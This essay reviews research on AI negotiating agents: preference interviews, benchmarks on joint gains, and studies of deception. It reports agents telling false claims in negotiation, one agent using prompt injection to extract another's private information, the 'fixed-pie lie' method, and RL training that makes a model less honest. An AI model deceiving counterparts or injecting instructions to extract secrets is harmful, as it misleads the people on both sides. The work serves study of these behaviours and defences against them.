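Language models can hold the conversations needed to elicit preferences, but they have to learn which question to ask next. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained one to interview people about films. They started with full written profiles of viewers and had Google's Gemini 2.0 write a question for each piece of information, ordered from general to specific. They then deleted the answers one at a time, starting with the most specific, until each profile was empty. A smaller model, Gemma, learned to reverse this process by asking the question that would fill the next gap in a partial profile.

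The method is based on an idea from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by reversing the gradual addition of noise. The resulting model asked about genres before directors and reconstructed the profiles more accurately. Keeping both questions and answers in the profile also helped the model avoid repeating itself.

A second language model simulated the viewers in the test. It answered from the complete profile and said "I don't know" when the profile contained nothing relevant. Montazeralghaem and colleagues took that reply to mean the viewer had no particular preference. But a job candidate who says "I don't know" may have a strong preference they haven't worked out yet, and a good interviewer would keep asking.

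A film profile also lists what someone likes, which isn't enough for a negotiation. Nearly every job candidate likes both high pay and control over their hours, so to logroll, the agent has to learn how much of one the candidate would give up for the other. A model trained to fill in profiles hasn't been trained to learn that.

### Swapping books through Claude

Anthropic tested agents on real people's preferences in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices (201 people, according to Colliander) each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then represented each person on an open trading floor, where it pitched the book, haggled and made deals with the other agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

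The participants also ranked 10 books by how much each interested them, so Anthropic could score how well the agents represented them. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs of books. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

A 61% match is also much closer to random guessing than to full understanding. Ten books make 45 pairs, so random guessing would get 22 or 23 right on average, while a 61% match is about 27. Suppose two agents agree to swap because each predicts that its principal will prefer the other's book. If each prediction is right 61% of the time and the errors are unrelated, both people gain in about 37% of swaps, compared with 25% if the swaps were random. Both lose in about 15%, and in the remaining 48% one gains and the other loses.

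Agents can improve these odds by trading only when the difference looks large. An agent can learn in five minutes that someone loves thrillers and hates self-help, though perhaps not which of two thrillers they would prefer. Still, the calculation shows that two honest agents can make a deal that leaves both principals worse off.

Anthropic found that the agents on the trading floor traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the participants. An agent in this position would probably gain more from a few more minutes with its principal than from a better haggling technique.

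Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. In the comparison Colliander describes, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus raised its score by about 0.12, six times as much.

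The instructions may have had a small effect partly because the agents lacked information. An agent can hardly be considerate towards people whose tastes it doesn't know, and being ruthless gains it little when it is unsure which book its principal wants. The stronger model might have done better because it bargained more skilfully, inferred more from the same chat, or both.

These results come from one company's staff, who probably know better than most people how to give Claude useful information. The stakes were a second-hand book, and the agents on both sides ran on Claude models. The re-runs make the comparison between models more reliable, but only for these 201 people. A ranking of books also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one book to another, and strength of preference matters a great deal when someone decides how much salary to give up.

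Knowing a client's taste isn't enough, either. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), one agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but still made a purchase of little use to him, because nobody had told it what he already had.

Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client. For the job offer, the agent could predict which of several packages the candidate would choose, and the candidate could correct it before the talks begin. A single question comparing full flexibility at the lowest salary with no flexibility at the highest salary would be enough to expose the swapped weights.

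### What the agent knows, it can leak

A long interview makes an agent more useful and more dangerous to its principal. By the end, the agent may know that the candidate's other offer is worth only 40 points, that their visa runs out on Friday, and that they are anxious about money. An employer that learned about the other offer could push for the 42/82 deal.

The agent might carelessly mention these things in a message, or the other side might extract them. Anthropic warns that markets full of agents may bring attempts to make the agents reveal information they shouldn't. Colliander writes that in a study of more than 180,000 negotiations by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School and colleagues, one agent tried to get private information out of another by prompt injection, which means slipping instructions for the other agent into a message.

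A principal can limit the damage by not telling the agent the true walk-away value. Suppose the candidate tells the agent to refuse anything below 55 points and to come back for permission if the employer won't go that high. If the employer learns this limit, it can push the candidate down to 55, which is 15 points less than the full trade. Had it learned the true walk-away value, the loss could have been 28. But asking for permission interrupts the candidate again, and the deal may be lost if the employer's deadline passes while the candidate is asleep.

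The candidate could also have one system conduct the interview and pass only the scores to the negotiating agent. That agent couldn't reveal the visa deadline, because it would never have learned of it. But it wouldn't know about the school run either, so if the employer offered to move the Wednesday meeting, the agent couldn't tell that this solved the problem.

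## Do language-model agents find joint gains?

In most tests of negotiating agents, researchers give each agent a private score sheet instead of an interview with the client, then see what deal it reaches with a counterpart whose score sheet is different. The older contests between programs used the same setup. The main difference is that language-model agents can talk as well as exchange offers.

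In some tests, the best agents find nearly all of the available joint value, but in another test, newer models miss a third or more of it. This difference is partly due to how the tests are scored.

### Scoring a deal

Zhu and colleagues add up what both sides gain over their walk-away values and divide the sum by the largest total the case allows. In the job-offer case, the largest total is 60 points.

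| Deal | Surplus (candidate / employer) | Total surplus | Share of the largest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | 10 / 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Employer takes all the salary and 40% of the flexibility | 2 / 42 | 44 | 73% |
| Full trade | 30 / 30 | 60 | 100% |

The 42/82 deal scores only 73%, although it is on the Pareto frontier, so a low score doesn't always mean that the parties missed a deal that was better for both. This problem disappears when the parties can pay each other, because whoever gains from a change can compensate the other.

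The score also depends on how much a careless deal would earn. An even split gets 33% in the job offer, but in other cases a careless deal does much better. In the supply contracts that Liang and Xu used, the seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. The two have to agree on the order size and a single payment for the whole order. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40.

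The payment moves money between the two firms, so the joint value depends only on the quantity. If demand follows a bell curve with the spread Liang and Xu chose, the best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. Two firms that ignored the buyer's information and always ordered 60 would still get about 83% of the possible surplus when demand is high and 62% when it is low. Without a similar baseline for each test, it's hard to tell whether scores of 95% on one and 60% on another reflect different levels of skill.

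### Two copies of a model against two students

Zhu and colleagues gave 23 pairs of business students a case about hiring a consultant for a few months. The recruiter and the candidate negotiated the start date, division, city, salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. The candidate had a debt to pay, so a signing bonus was worth more to them, up to a limit, than the same amount of salary. The recruiter gained more by placing the consultant in a particular division and city. The students found most of the value in these differences, and their deals averaged 87.4% of the largest possible combined value.

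Thirteen language models from 2025 then played the same case, with two copies of each model negotiating against each other 20 times. GPT-5 averaged 96.0%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and xAI's Grok 4 94.3%, all significantly better than the students. Six models did significantly worse, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.4%. The other four did not differ significantly from the students. Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to 80% in nearly every run, which suggests that it kept settling for much the same mediocre package.

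These 13 models were a select group. In an earlier round, Zhu and colleagues had 149 models play the consultant case six times each. Only 20 reached a valid deal every time, with matching terms and neither side below its walk-away value. The team took those 20, removed duplicates and unstable models, and added some new ones. An average model would presumably have done worse and might often have failed to produce a usable contract.

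Zhu and colleagues also tested whether an agent does better if it first thinks about the other side. Before each message, the agent wrote two private notes. The first recorded both sides' latest offers, the best package so far, and how important each issue seemed to the counterpart (high, medium or low), with guesses marked as such. The second set a goal for the round and drafted an offer.

The first note does in words what the older programs did by counting offers. In one transcript, a recruiter offered a $40,000 signing bonus and later went back to $25,000. The candidate's agent had recorded the earlier figure in its notes and asked for the $40,000 again in its next message. For the second note, the agent was instructed to give up issues that mattered little to it for issues that mattered a lot to the counterpart, so some of the improvement may come simply from telling the model to logroll.

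With the notes, no model did significantly worse than the students, and five did significantly better. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80.0% to 90.3%, and Grok 3 from 85.4% to 96.2%. GPT-5 had little room to improve and hardly changed.

But these averages include only the runs that ended in a deal, and some models reached fewer deals with the notes. In the last column below, a run without a deal counts as zero, since it creates no surplus.

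| Model | Notes | Deals in 20 runs | Average score per deal | Average score per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | No | 19 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 19 | 97% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 19 | 80% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Grok 3 | No | 19 | 85% | 81% |
| Grok 3 | Yes | 15 | 96% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 20 | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 12 | 86% | 52% |

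The notes clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5. With the notes, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got better terms when they reached a deal, but they failed to reach one so often that their principals would have been better off, on average, without the notes. Twenty runs is a small sample, and some of the failures may have been mistakes in writing down the final terms rather than real deadlocks, though both leave the principal without a contract.

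### Many deals, few good ones

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested newer models and found that they left much more value unrealized. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in which agents buy and sell consumer goods, taxi rides, restaurant meals and flat rentals. The agents look at product photos, exchange messages and propose complete contracts covering the price and terms such as delivery time or lease length. They reach a deal if both propose the same contract within 20 rounds.

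AgenticPay measures everything in money, which makes it easy to separate creating value from claiming it. Each side's gain depends on both the price and the other terms. A higher price costs the buyer exactly what it gives the seller, so only the other terms can change the total gain.

If a tenant would pay up to $1,500 a month for a flat on a short lease and the landlord would accept $1,200, a short lease yields a surplus of $300 a month. A long lease is worth $150 a month more to the landlord and $50 less to the tenant, who loses some freedom, so it raises the surplus to $400, the largest possible.

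| Contract | Tenant's gain | Landlord's gain | Share of possible surplus | Product of the two shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short lease at $1,350 | $150 | $150 | 75% | 0.14 |
| Long lease at $1,100 | $350 | $50 | 100% | 0.11 |
| Long lease at $1,250 | $200 | $200 | 100% | 0.25 |

The last column expresses each side's gain as a share of the $400 and multiplies the two shares, as Nash's rule would. The product reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the parties find all the surplus and divide it equally. AgenticPay's main score is based on this product. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 42.3 out of 100, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 35.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 34.8.

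A low product can come from wasted surplus or an uneven split. The first two contracts above have similar products, but the first wastes a quarter of the surplus and the second gives nearly all of it to the tenant. Liu and colleagues therefore also test for each problem separately, counting a deal as efficient if it comes within 5% of the largest possible surplus and as fair if the product is at least 0.20. The fairness test is somewhat loose, since a deal that captures all the surplus passes with a split as uneven as 72/28.

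Few deals were both efficient and fair, with no model exceeding 8.9%. Agents ran out of time in at most 8.2% of tasks, but their deals captured on average only 57% to 67% of the possible surplus, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached efficient deals most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both efficient and fair. GPT-5.4's agreements were efficient less often, at 14.5%, but nearly as many were both efficient and fair, at 8.1%.

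Low timeout rates may hide a further problem. GPT-5.4's agreements captured at least 57% of the possible surplus on average, but its average over all tasks was 41% when Liu and colleagues counted failures and loss-making deals as zero. It ran out of time in only 3.1% of tasks, too few to explain the gap. Many of its contracts must have been invalid for another reason, most likely because they left one side worse off than no deal.

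The low scores don't seem to depend on how the terms are valued. Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts with the non-price terms worth half as much or 50% more, and again with diminishing returns, and every model stayed far below the maximum. The models date from early 2026 and are no longer the newest, so these results don't show the limit of what agents can do.

### Why newer models did worse

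It is unlikely that models became worse at finding trades between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The two benchmarks require different things, and the minimum score for a careless deal may differ too.

AgenticPay makes it harder for agents to learn each other's priorities. According to Liu and colleagues, the prompts include an instruction to keep preferences confidential. A tenant's agent that follows this instruction can't say that it dislikes long leases, which is the kind of disclosure that makes a trade possible. It can still reveal its priorities through its offers, but the agents settled after only three to seven rounds on average, so there were few offers to learn from.

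The AgenticPay agents also write private notes before each message. They are asked to estimate the counterpart's worst acceptable price and its tactics but, unlike the agents in the consultant case, aren't separately asked which terms matter most to it. An agent can't tell from an estimate of the landlord's lowest price that a long lease is worth offering.

This can't explain everything, since GPT-5 found 96% of the value in the consultant case without any notes. When Liu and colleagues removed the notes from Qwen3-VL-32B, one of Alibaba's open models, its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in tasks with one buyer and one seller. A more elaborate method, in which the agent simulated the counterpart's responses, added only 1.4 points to its average on a smaller set of tasks.

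Most AgenticPay tasks also involve several buyers or sellers, so an agent may lose value by choosing the wrong partner even if it negotiates well with that partner. The average score across models was 36.4 in two-party tasks and 30.7 in the larger markets, though even the two-party score is low.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to negotiate but not to create value. I think that goes too far, because the agents may have missed trades by obeying the instruction to keep their preferences confidential. To find out, someone would have to rerun the same tasks and let the agents disclose their priorities but keep their price limits secret.

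The agents in Liang and Xu's supply contracts start with far more information. The prompt gives both sides the production cost, the resale price and the formulas for both firms' profits. The seller lacks only one fact, whether demand is high or low. Once the buyer reveals it, either agent can work out the best order. Under these conditions, the agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus.

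Liang and Xu tested nine models from three companies, ranging from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Every agent in their main supply-contract tests had the same plain instructions, whereas people wrote the instructions for agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. The strongest model from each company realised 98.9% of the surplus on average, compared with 91.0% for the weakest.

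So agents do well when they mainly have to calculate the best deal from known facts. In AgenticPay and the consultant case, they have to find out what the other side wants, and their results depend much more on the model and on what its instructions encourage it to ask.

### Signing a deal that is worse than none

An agent that usually reaches agreement may also agree when it shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a case in which no deal is possible. A prominent family will sell a landmark house only if the house stays a home and the buyer reveals its plans. The buyer wants to redevelop the site and must keep this secret. No price can settle the conflict, so both sides should walk away.

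Of 232 models that played the case six times each, only 149 walked away every time. A real principal whose agent failed to walk away could end up with a contract that breaks the principal's own conditions, perhaps without knowing it until later.

Arithmetic errors are another source of bad contracts. Zhu and colleagues asked agents to report what each final deal was worth to them. In cases with several issues, GPT-5.2 was right every time and GPT-5 almost every time, but GPT-4.1 was right only 5.4% of the time and Grok 3 only 15.3%. Poor arithmetic didn't stop Grok 3 from finding good trades, though. With its private notes, it found 96% of the value in the consultant deals it completed.

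Poor arithmetic does more harm when an agent has to decide whether to refuse a deal. The share of GPT-4.1's multi-issue deals that left a party below its walk-away value rose from 3.2% without the notes to 10.4% with them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra text makes the task harder for weaker models, which already have to process long instructions and a growing transcript.

In the supply contracts, a buyer can accept a losing deal by treating expected demand as certain. A buyer that expects demand of about 40 units might order 40 and calculate that it will earn 40 × $60 = $2,400. But it will sell fewer than 40 if demand is lower and can't sell more than 40 if demand is higher, so its expected revenue is only about $2,160. If it pays $2,250 for the order, it expects to make $150 but will lose about $90 on average.

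Liang and Xu found loss-making contracts of this kind in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range models and none between the strongest. Most involved GPT-4o-mini, which signed them in 36.2% of its negotiations, or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which signed them in 20.0%. Both models answer without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the same bottom tier but can reason before answering, signed them in 2.9%.

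The buyer paid more than its expected revenue in 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, and the seller accepted less than its costs in the other 29. Both sides had instructions to reject losses, so the models either miscalculated or failed to apply the rule. A principal can prevent this without a better negotiator by using ordinary software to calculate what a contract is worth before the agent signs it. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models.

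### The cost of talking longer

Liang and Xu also compared the agents with a Bayesian benchmark, in which two perfectly calculating firms each learn what they can from the other's offers. These firms need only 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer starts, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller starts, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would take. A low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round.

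The language-model agents needed 2.98 rounds. Sellers that made the first offer proposed an average of 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the best orders for the two kinds of buyer. An offer of that size suits neither kind very well and does little to reveal which kind the seller is facing. A seller could instead have offered a choice between two contracts, one for 80 units and one for 40, priced so that each kind of buyer would choose the one meant for it.

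Under the instructions in most of the experiments, each extra round reduced a deal's value by 10% for a patient party and by 60% for the least patient. At these rates, delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. Missed deals and poor terms raised the total shortfall to between 25% and 39%.

These losses may be smaller in practice, since a round takes two agents only seconds. Liang and Xu treat the figures as a stress test, not as an estimate of the actual losses from waiting. In a company, delay is more likely to come from waiting for a manager to approve each offer. The extra rounds may even help, since the strongest models took the longest to agree, at 3.25 rounds, and also realised the most surplus before Liang and Xu subtracted the losses from delay.

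### Similar totals from different behaviour

Earlier benchmarks tested fewer and much weaker models. Zhu and colleagues mention two from 2024, which covered six and four models. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but one experiment with models from 2024 is still useful because people played exactly the same games as the models.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paid 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another valued it at 90 cents, the first could give the second a blue chip in exchange for a green one. The first player would gain 30 cents and the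 second 40.

On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or refused. There was no conversation. The players kept what they gained, so they had a reason to trade well. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian program written for the game. Each group contained only one kind of player.

In the three-colour version, people captured 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62%, a negligible difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45% across versions. The Bayesian program did best, with 74% to 80%. It updated its estimates of the other players' values after each decision and proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account how likely the others were to accept.

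GPT-4o and the people reached similar totals in very different ways. People mostly offered about as many chips as they requested, and many later said they had tried to be fair. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and more of their proposals than people's would have left the proposer worse off. Other copies of the same model readily accepted. The Bayesian program requested more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused.

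GPT-4o's generosity did little visible harm because the other player was just as generous. Against the Bayesian program, GPT-4o might have given away most of its gains. It's also unclear how well the program would do outside its own group. The other players in that group accepted any swap that gained them something, whereas people may refuse a profitable offer that seems greedy. Qian and colleagues didn't mix the groups, so their experiment doesn't settle either point.

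Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models in the chip game, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

### What a model's games against itself can hide

The supply contracts show more directly how misleading same-model pairings can be. When Qwen3-Max played both sides, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, but this may partly reflect weak selling rather than skill at buying. Against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max got about 60% as a buyer and only 27% as a seller.

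Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite pattern. Its games against itself ended close to an even split, because both sides bargained equally hard. Against the other two models, it took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Mixing the models changed how the surplus was divided much more than its size, since all the mixed pairs reached agreement and realised at least 95% of the possible surplus.

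In Zhu and colleagues' tests too, the model that claimed the largest share of the surplus did not find the most joint value. Claude Opus 4.5 missed about a fifth of the available value when it played itself. Yet without notes it took 58.9% of the surplus against other models in multi-issue cases, the largest share of any model. A company that chose an agent by its share of the surplus might therefore have picked Claude Opus 4.5 over GPT-5, the better choice for joint value. With the notes, Claude's share fell to 50.8%, although the value it found against itself rose.

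### Playing against students

Zhu and colleagues also had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of their course. In one case, the students sold a small building to the agent, with only the price to settle. The bargaining range was $200,000 wide, and in 68 completed deals GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of it, or about $120,500. The agent took 58% without private notes and 62% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

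The result is concerning for people who bargain over a price with an agent, since these students had just spent a semester learning to negotiate. But GPT-5 was always the buyer against student sellers, so if this case favours the buyer, some of the agent's lead comes from its role.

In the other case, the students negotiated seven issues with GPT-5 in talks about a senior marketing job, playing either the recruiter or the candidate. They had just had a lesson on trading across issues. In 40 completed deals, the students got 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 got 46.2%. The difference wasn't significant, and the data are consistent with a student share anywhere from 45% to 63%.

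Both sides in the marketing case prefer more work in the office. This is the kind of compatible issue that people overlooked in Thompson and Hastie's research. In the two transcripts that Zhu and colleagues print from the case, the parties agree on no remote work by the second round, so they at least avoid that mistake.

People may be safer negotiating over several issues than over one, because a person who can trade one issue for another has more ways to resist pressure on price. But the lesson the students received just before the marketing case could also explain the difference. Someone who has never heard of logrolling might do much worse against the same agent.

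### How often the agents lied

When the models negotiated with each other, Zhu and colleagues had another language model check every message against the facts in the agent's instructions and count the false claims. A rate of 0.5 lies per message means an average of one lie for every two messages, with each lie in a message counted separately. The multi-issue figures below come from the marketing job and a licensing case. The price-only case involved a homeowner who needs a contractor to clear storm damage.

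| Model, without notes | Lies per message, several issues | Lies per message, price only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The rate was higher in the price-only case for 12 of the 13 models, all but Gemini 3 Pro. Zhu and colleagues think this is because an agent that can discuss only the price has to rely on claims about costs, urgency or rival quotes that the other side can't check. An agent with several issues to discuss can make a better offer instead. This is plausible, but the only price-only case involved a homeowner with a fallen tree, which may invite such claims more than other cases would.

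Agents that lied more than their counterparts got a slightly larger share of the surplus on average. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, telling one more lie per message than the counterpart was associated with a share 3.23 percentage points larger. That is a very large difference in lying, about six extra lies in a six-round negotiation. For a more typical difference, the share was 1.9 points larger.

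Agents that seemed more honest and cooperative got slightly less. The judge rated each agent's suitability for repeat business, and agents with a typical advantage on this rating got 1.8 points less. Neither link shows cause and effect. An agent that bargains hard may both lie more and concede less, and the extra share could come from conceding less.

The estimate also leaves out price-only bargaining, where most of these models lied more and where any gain for one side comes entirely from the other.

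## When do negotiating agents deceive, and does it pay?

Zhu and colleagues counted lies per message, which treats every false claim alike. But when an employer exaggerates its interest in another applicant, that lie differs from inventing a company rule in what the candidate can check, how much the candidate can lose, and whether most negotiators would consider the lie fair.

### Four kinds of misrepresentation

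| Kind | What the employer's agent might do in the job offer | How the candidate could test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bluff about a walk-away value | Say that another applicant will sign tomorrow for the lowest salary | Hold out, and risk losing the job |
| False fact | Say that company rules cap home working at three days a week | Ask to see the rules |
| Feigned priority | Say that flexibility matters most to the company too | Offer two packages and see which one it picks |
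| Selective silence | Say nothing about its plan to close the local office in the spring | Ask about the office |

A successful bluff about a walk-away value mostly moves points from the candidate to the employer. If the bluff fails, both may lose a deal that would have suited them. Faking a priority can also reduce the deal's total value, since the employer that copied the candidate's priorities gained less than the candidate lost. If the employer states a false fact or misleads by staying silent, the candidate may sign a contract they have misunderstood.

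An employer can keep its walk-away value private without misleading the candidate, who knows that the employer has one and isn't revealing it. But keeping quiet about the office creates a false belief if the candidate is plainly bargaining on the assumption that it will stay open.

An agent can also mislead with true statements. If asked about the office, it might reply that the company has been in the building for twenty years and loves the neighbourhood. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues call this paltering and distinguish it from making false statements and from failing to disclose information. They found that negotiators who palter claim more value but risk a deadlock and a damaged reputation. A judge that checks each sentence against the facts would not flag the reply about the building.

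None of these categories depends on whether there is anything in the software that resembles a wish to deceive.

### Pretending to concede

Some of the most effective lies in negotiation involve issues on which the two sides agree. In the start-date example, where both sides want September, the employer could claim to need someone in August, pretend to give way reluctantly, and ask for a lower salary in return, even though it has given up nothing.

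O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, looked for this tactic in a laboratory negotiation that included an issue of this kind. Participants used it in 28% of their negotiations. Some misstated what they wanted. Others waited for the counterpart to propose the outcome they preferred, then hid that it suited them. For example, an employer who also prefers September could sigh when the candidate asks for it and say "all right, if you insist".

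The tactic was more common among negotiators who cared mainly about their own result, and less common when both sides had realised they wanted the same thing. Those who used it got favourable outcomes, but negotiators' aspirations predicted these outcomes better than their understanding of the other side did. Ambitious people may both lie more and hold out for more, so some of the gain could come from holding out.

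A person who suspects deception can ask direct questions. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two studies. In the first, with 80 participants, direct questions and a feeling of solidarity between the parties each reduced deception. In the second, with 74 pairs, direct questions were particularly good at preventing lies of omission but may have increased outright lies. This makes sense because an employer asked about the office can no longer stay quiet, so it has to make something up if it still wants to hide the closure.

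An outright lie is at least easier to prove later, and the candidate may be able to check it before signing. The Program on Negotiation's *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation* recommends verifying claims with outside sources and getting written warranties. It also reports that Schweitzer and Croson expect "What is the return rate on your products?" to get more honest answers than "I assume that your products have a low return rate?", which invites a simple yes.

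Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, tested questions that presume a problem. In face-to-face recruitment meetings, these drew out more undesirable information than neutral questions or questions that presumed all was well, because they made the person asking seem assertive and knowledgeable. A candidate might therefore ask "when is this office going to close?" instead of "is the office staying open?" However, asking assertively about uncommon behaviour also made people think less of the questioner.

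It isn't clear how much of this applies to an AI agent. A human recruiter may reveal the secret because the candidate seems to know it already and getting caught would be embarrassing. An agent doesn't feel embarrassment, so its response to a question depends on how its makers trained it and what its principal told it.

### An agent that agrees with everything you want

In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson of the University of Southern California worked out how software could lie to people about its priorities and still seem fair. They start with a man and a woman who have to divide three apples and three oranges. The man values each piece of fruit at $5, while the woman values each apple at $10 and the oranges at nothing.

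| Deal | Man | Woman, as she claims | Woman, in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is honest and takes two apples | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| She claims to value all fruit at $5 and takes three apples | $15 | $15 | $30 |

The lie costs the man $5 and gains the woman $10, so their joint value rises from $40 to $45. The man, however, believes that they evenly split a basket worth $30.

A negotiator tells what Gratch and colleagues call the "fixed-pie lie" by claiming to have the same priorities as the counterpart. They cite a proof that when all issues are the same size and each side simply ranks them, no other false ranking does better. The lie is also easy to believe, because many people already make the fixed-sum error of assuming that the other side wants what they want.

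The agent has to learn a person's priorities before it can copy them. It asks for simple comparisons, such as "do you like apples better than oranges?", and chooses each question to limit how bad its offer could be if it had to make one with what it knows. People expect something in return for an answer, so the agent says each time that it has the same preference. When it has learned enough, it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that seems to split things equally.

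Suppose an agent and a person are dividing a pear, a banana and an apple. The agent values them at 3, 2 and 1 points, while the person values them at 1, 2 and 3. The person says they prefer the apple to the banana and the banana to the pear, and the agent claims to agree each time. It then offers them the apple and keeps the other two. The split looks even by the ranking they appear to share, since the apple is worth 3 points and the rest 2 + 1 = 3. By its true values, the agent gets 5 of its 6 possible points. If both had been honest, the agent could have taken the pear and the person the apple, with half the banana each, and both would have got 4 points.

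Claiming to share the person's preferences from the first question is risky. If the agent claims to love apples and then learns that the person can't stand them, it must either accept apples it doesn't want or admit that it lied. In simulations with five issues, the copying strategy did best once the agent had learned the person's whole ranking, but an honest agent did better at some earlier points.

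To test whether people would fall for the deception, Gratch and colleagues showed 75 online participants a conversation about dividing fruit and asked them to imagine they were in it. All participants saw the same final offer. Only the other side's earlier statements about its own preferences differed.

| What the other side said | Accepted the offer | Fairness (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
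| Falsely claimed the same preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Gave its real preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

People accepted the offer much more often when the other side lied, and they trusted the liar no less. Those who heard the truth could see that the other side was taking more than its share, and many rejected the offer even though they would have received the same fruit.

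This is good evidence that people judge a deal partly by what they believe the other side gets. It doesn't show that lying beats honesty in general, because the honest negotiator in the experiment was also greedy. An honest negotiator that offered an even split might have had its offers accepted as often as the liar's, though it would have kept less. The participants also read a script instead of bargaining and had nothing at stake.

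Gratch and colleagues developed the method partly to teach people how to resist it. One defence is to propose the reverse deal, which exposes the lie much as the candidate's two packages did. If the man suggests taking the apples and leaving the woman the oranges, she must accept a worthless share or contradict herself. A company whose agent claims different priorities to different customers also risks being caught if they compare what they were told.

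### Lies that nobody wrote

The designers of the fruit-dividing agent planned its lie, but a year later a similar tactic emerged unplanned in an experiment at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues built agents that negotiated in plain English over books, hats and balls, to which each side privately assigned different values. The agents learned first by imitating conversations between people, then by bargaining for points against another copy of themselves.

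In some of the resulting conversations, an agent showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to it and later gave it up as a concession. O'Connor and Carnevale had found almost the same tactic in people. Lewis and colleagues reported examples but not how often this happened. Nobody had rewarded the agents for deceiving, but they had been trained on many human negotiations, so it's hard to say whether they learned the tactic from people or through practice.

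*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) repeats this kind of training with a modern model and measures the effect on honesty. A buyer and a seller haggled over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. They made sealed offers, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure, but could send a message with each offer and had six rounds to reach a deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus.

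When the seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. Under the stronger method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The seller's honesty, which another language model scored from 0 to 4, fell by up to 0.72 points. Training the buyer instead lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus and the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points.

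The trained buyer's gain seems to have depended on the messages, since it nearly disappeared when Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed them and left only the prices. The trained seller still got higher prices without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. It was relying on extreme demands, and the conversation apparently helped get the untrained buyer, which stood in for people, to accept them.

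The judge's honesty scores may partly be marking down greedy offers as dishonest, if an example printed by Miceli-Barone and colleagues is typical. In it, a trained agent sends almost the same bland pleasantries as an untrained one and differs only in the prices it names. An opening price of $3 for rice isn't a false statement, though it may imply one.

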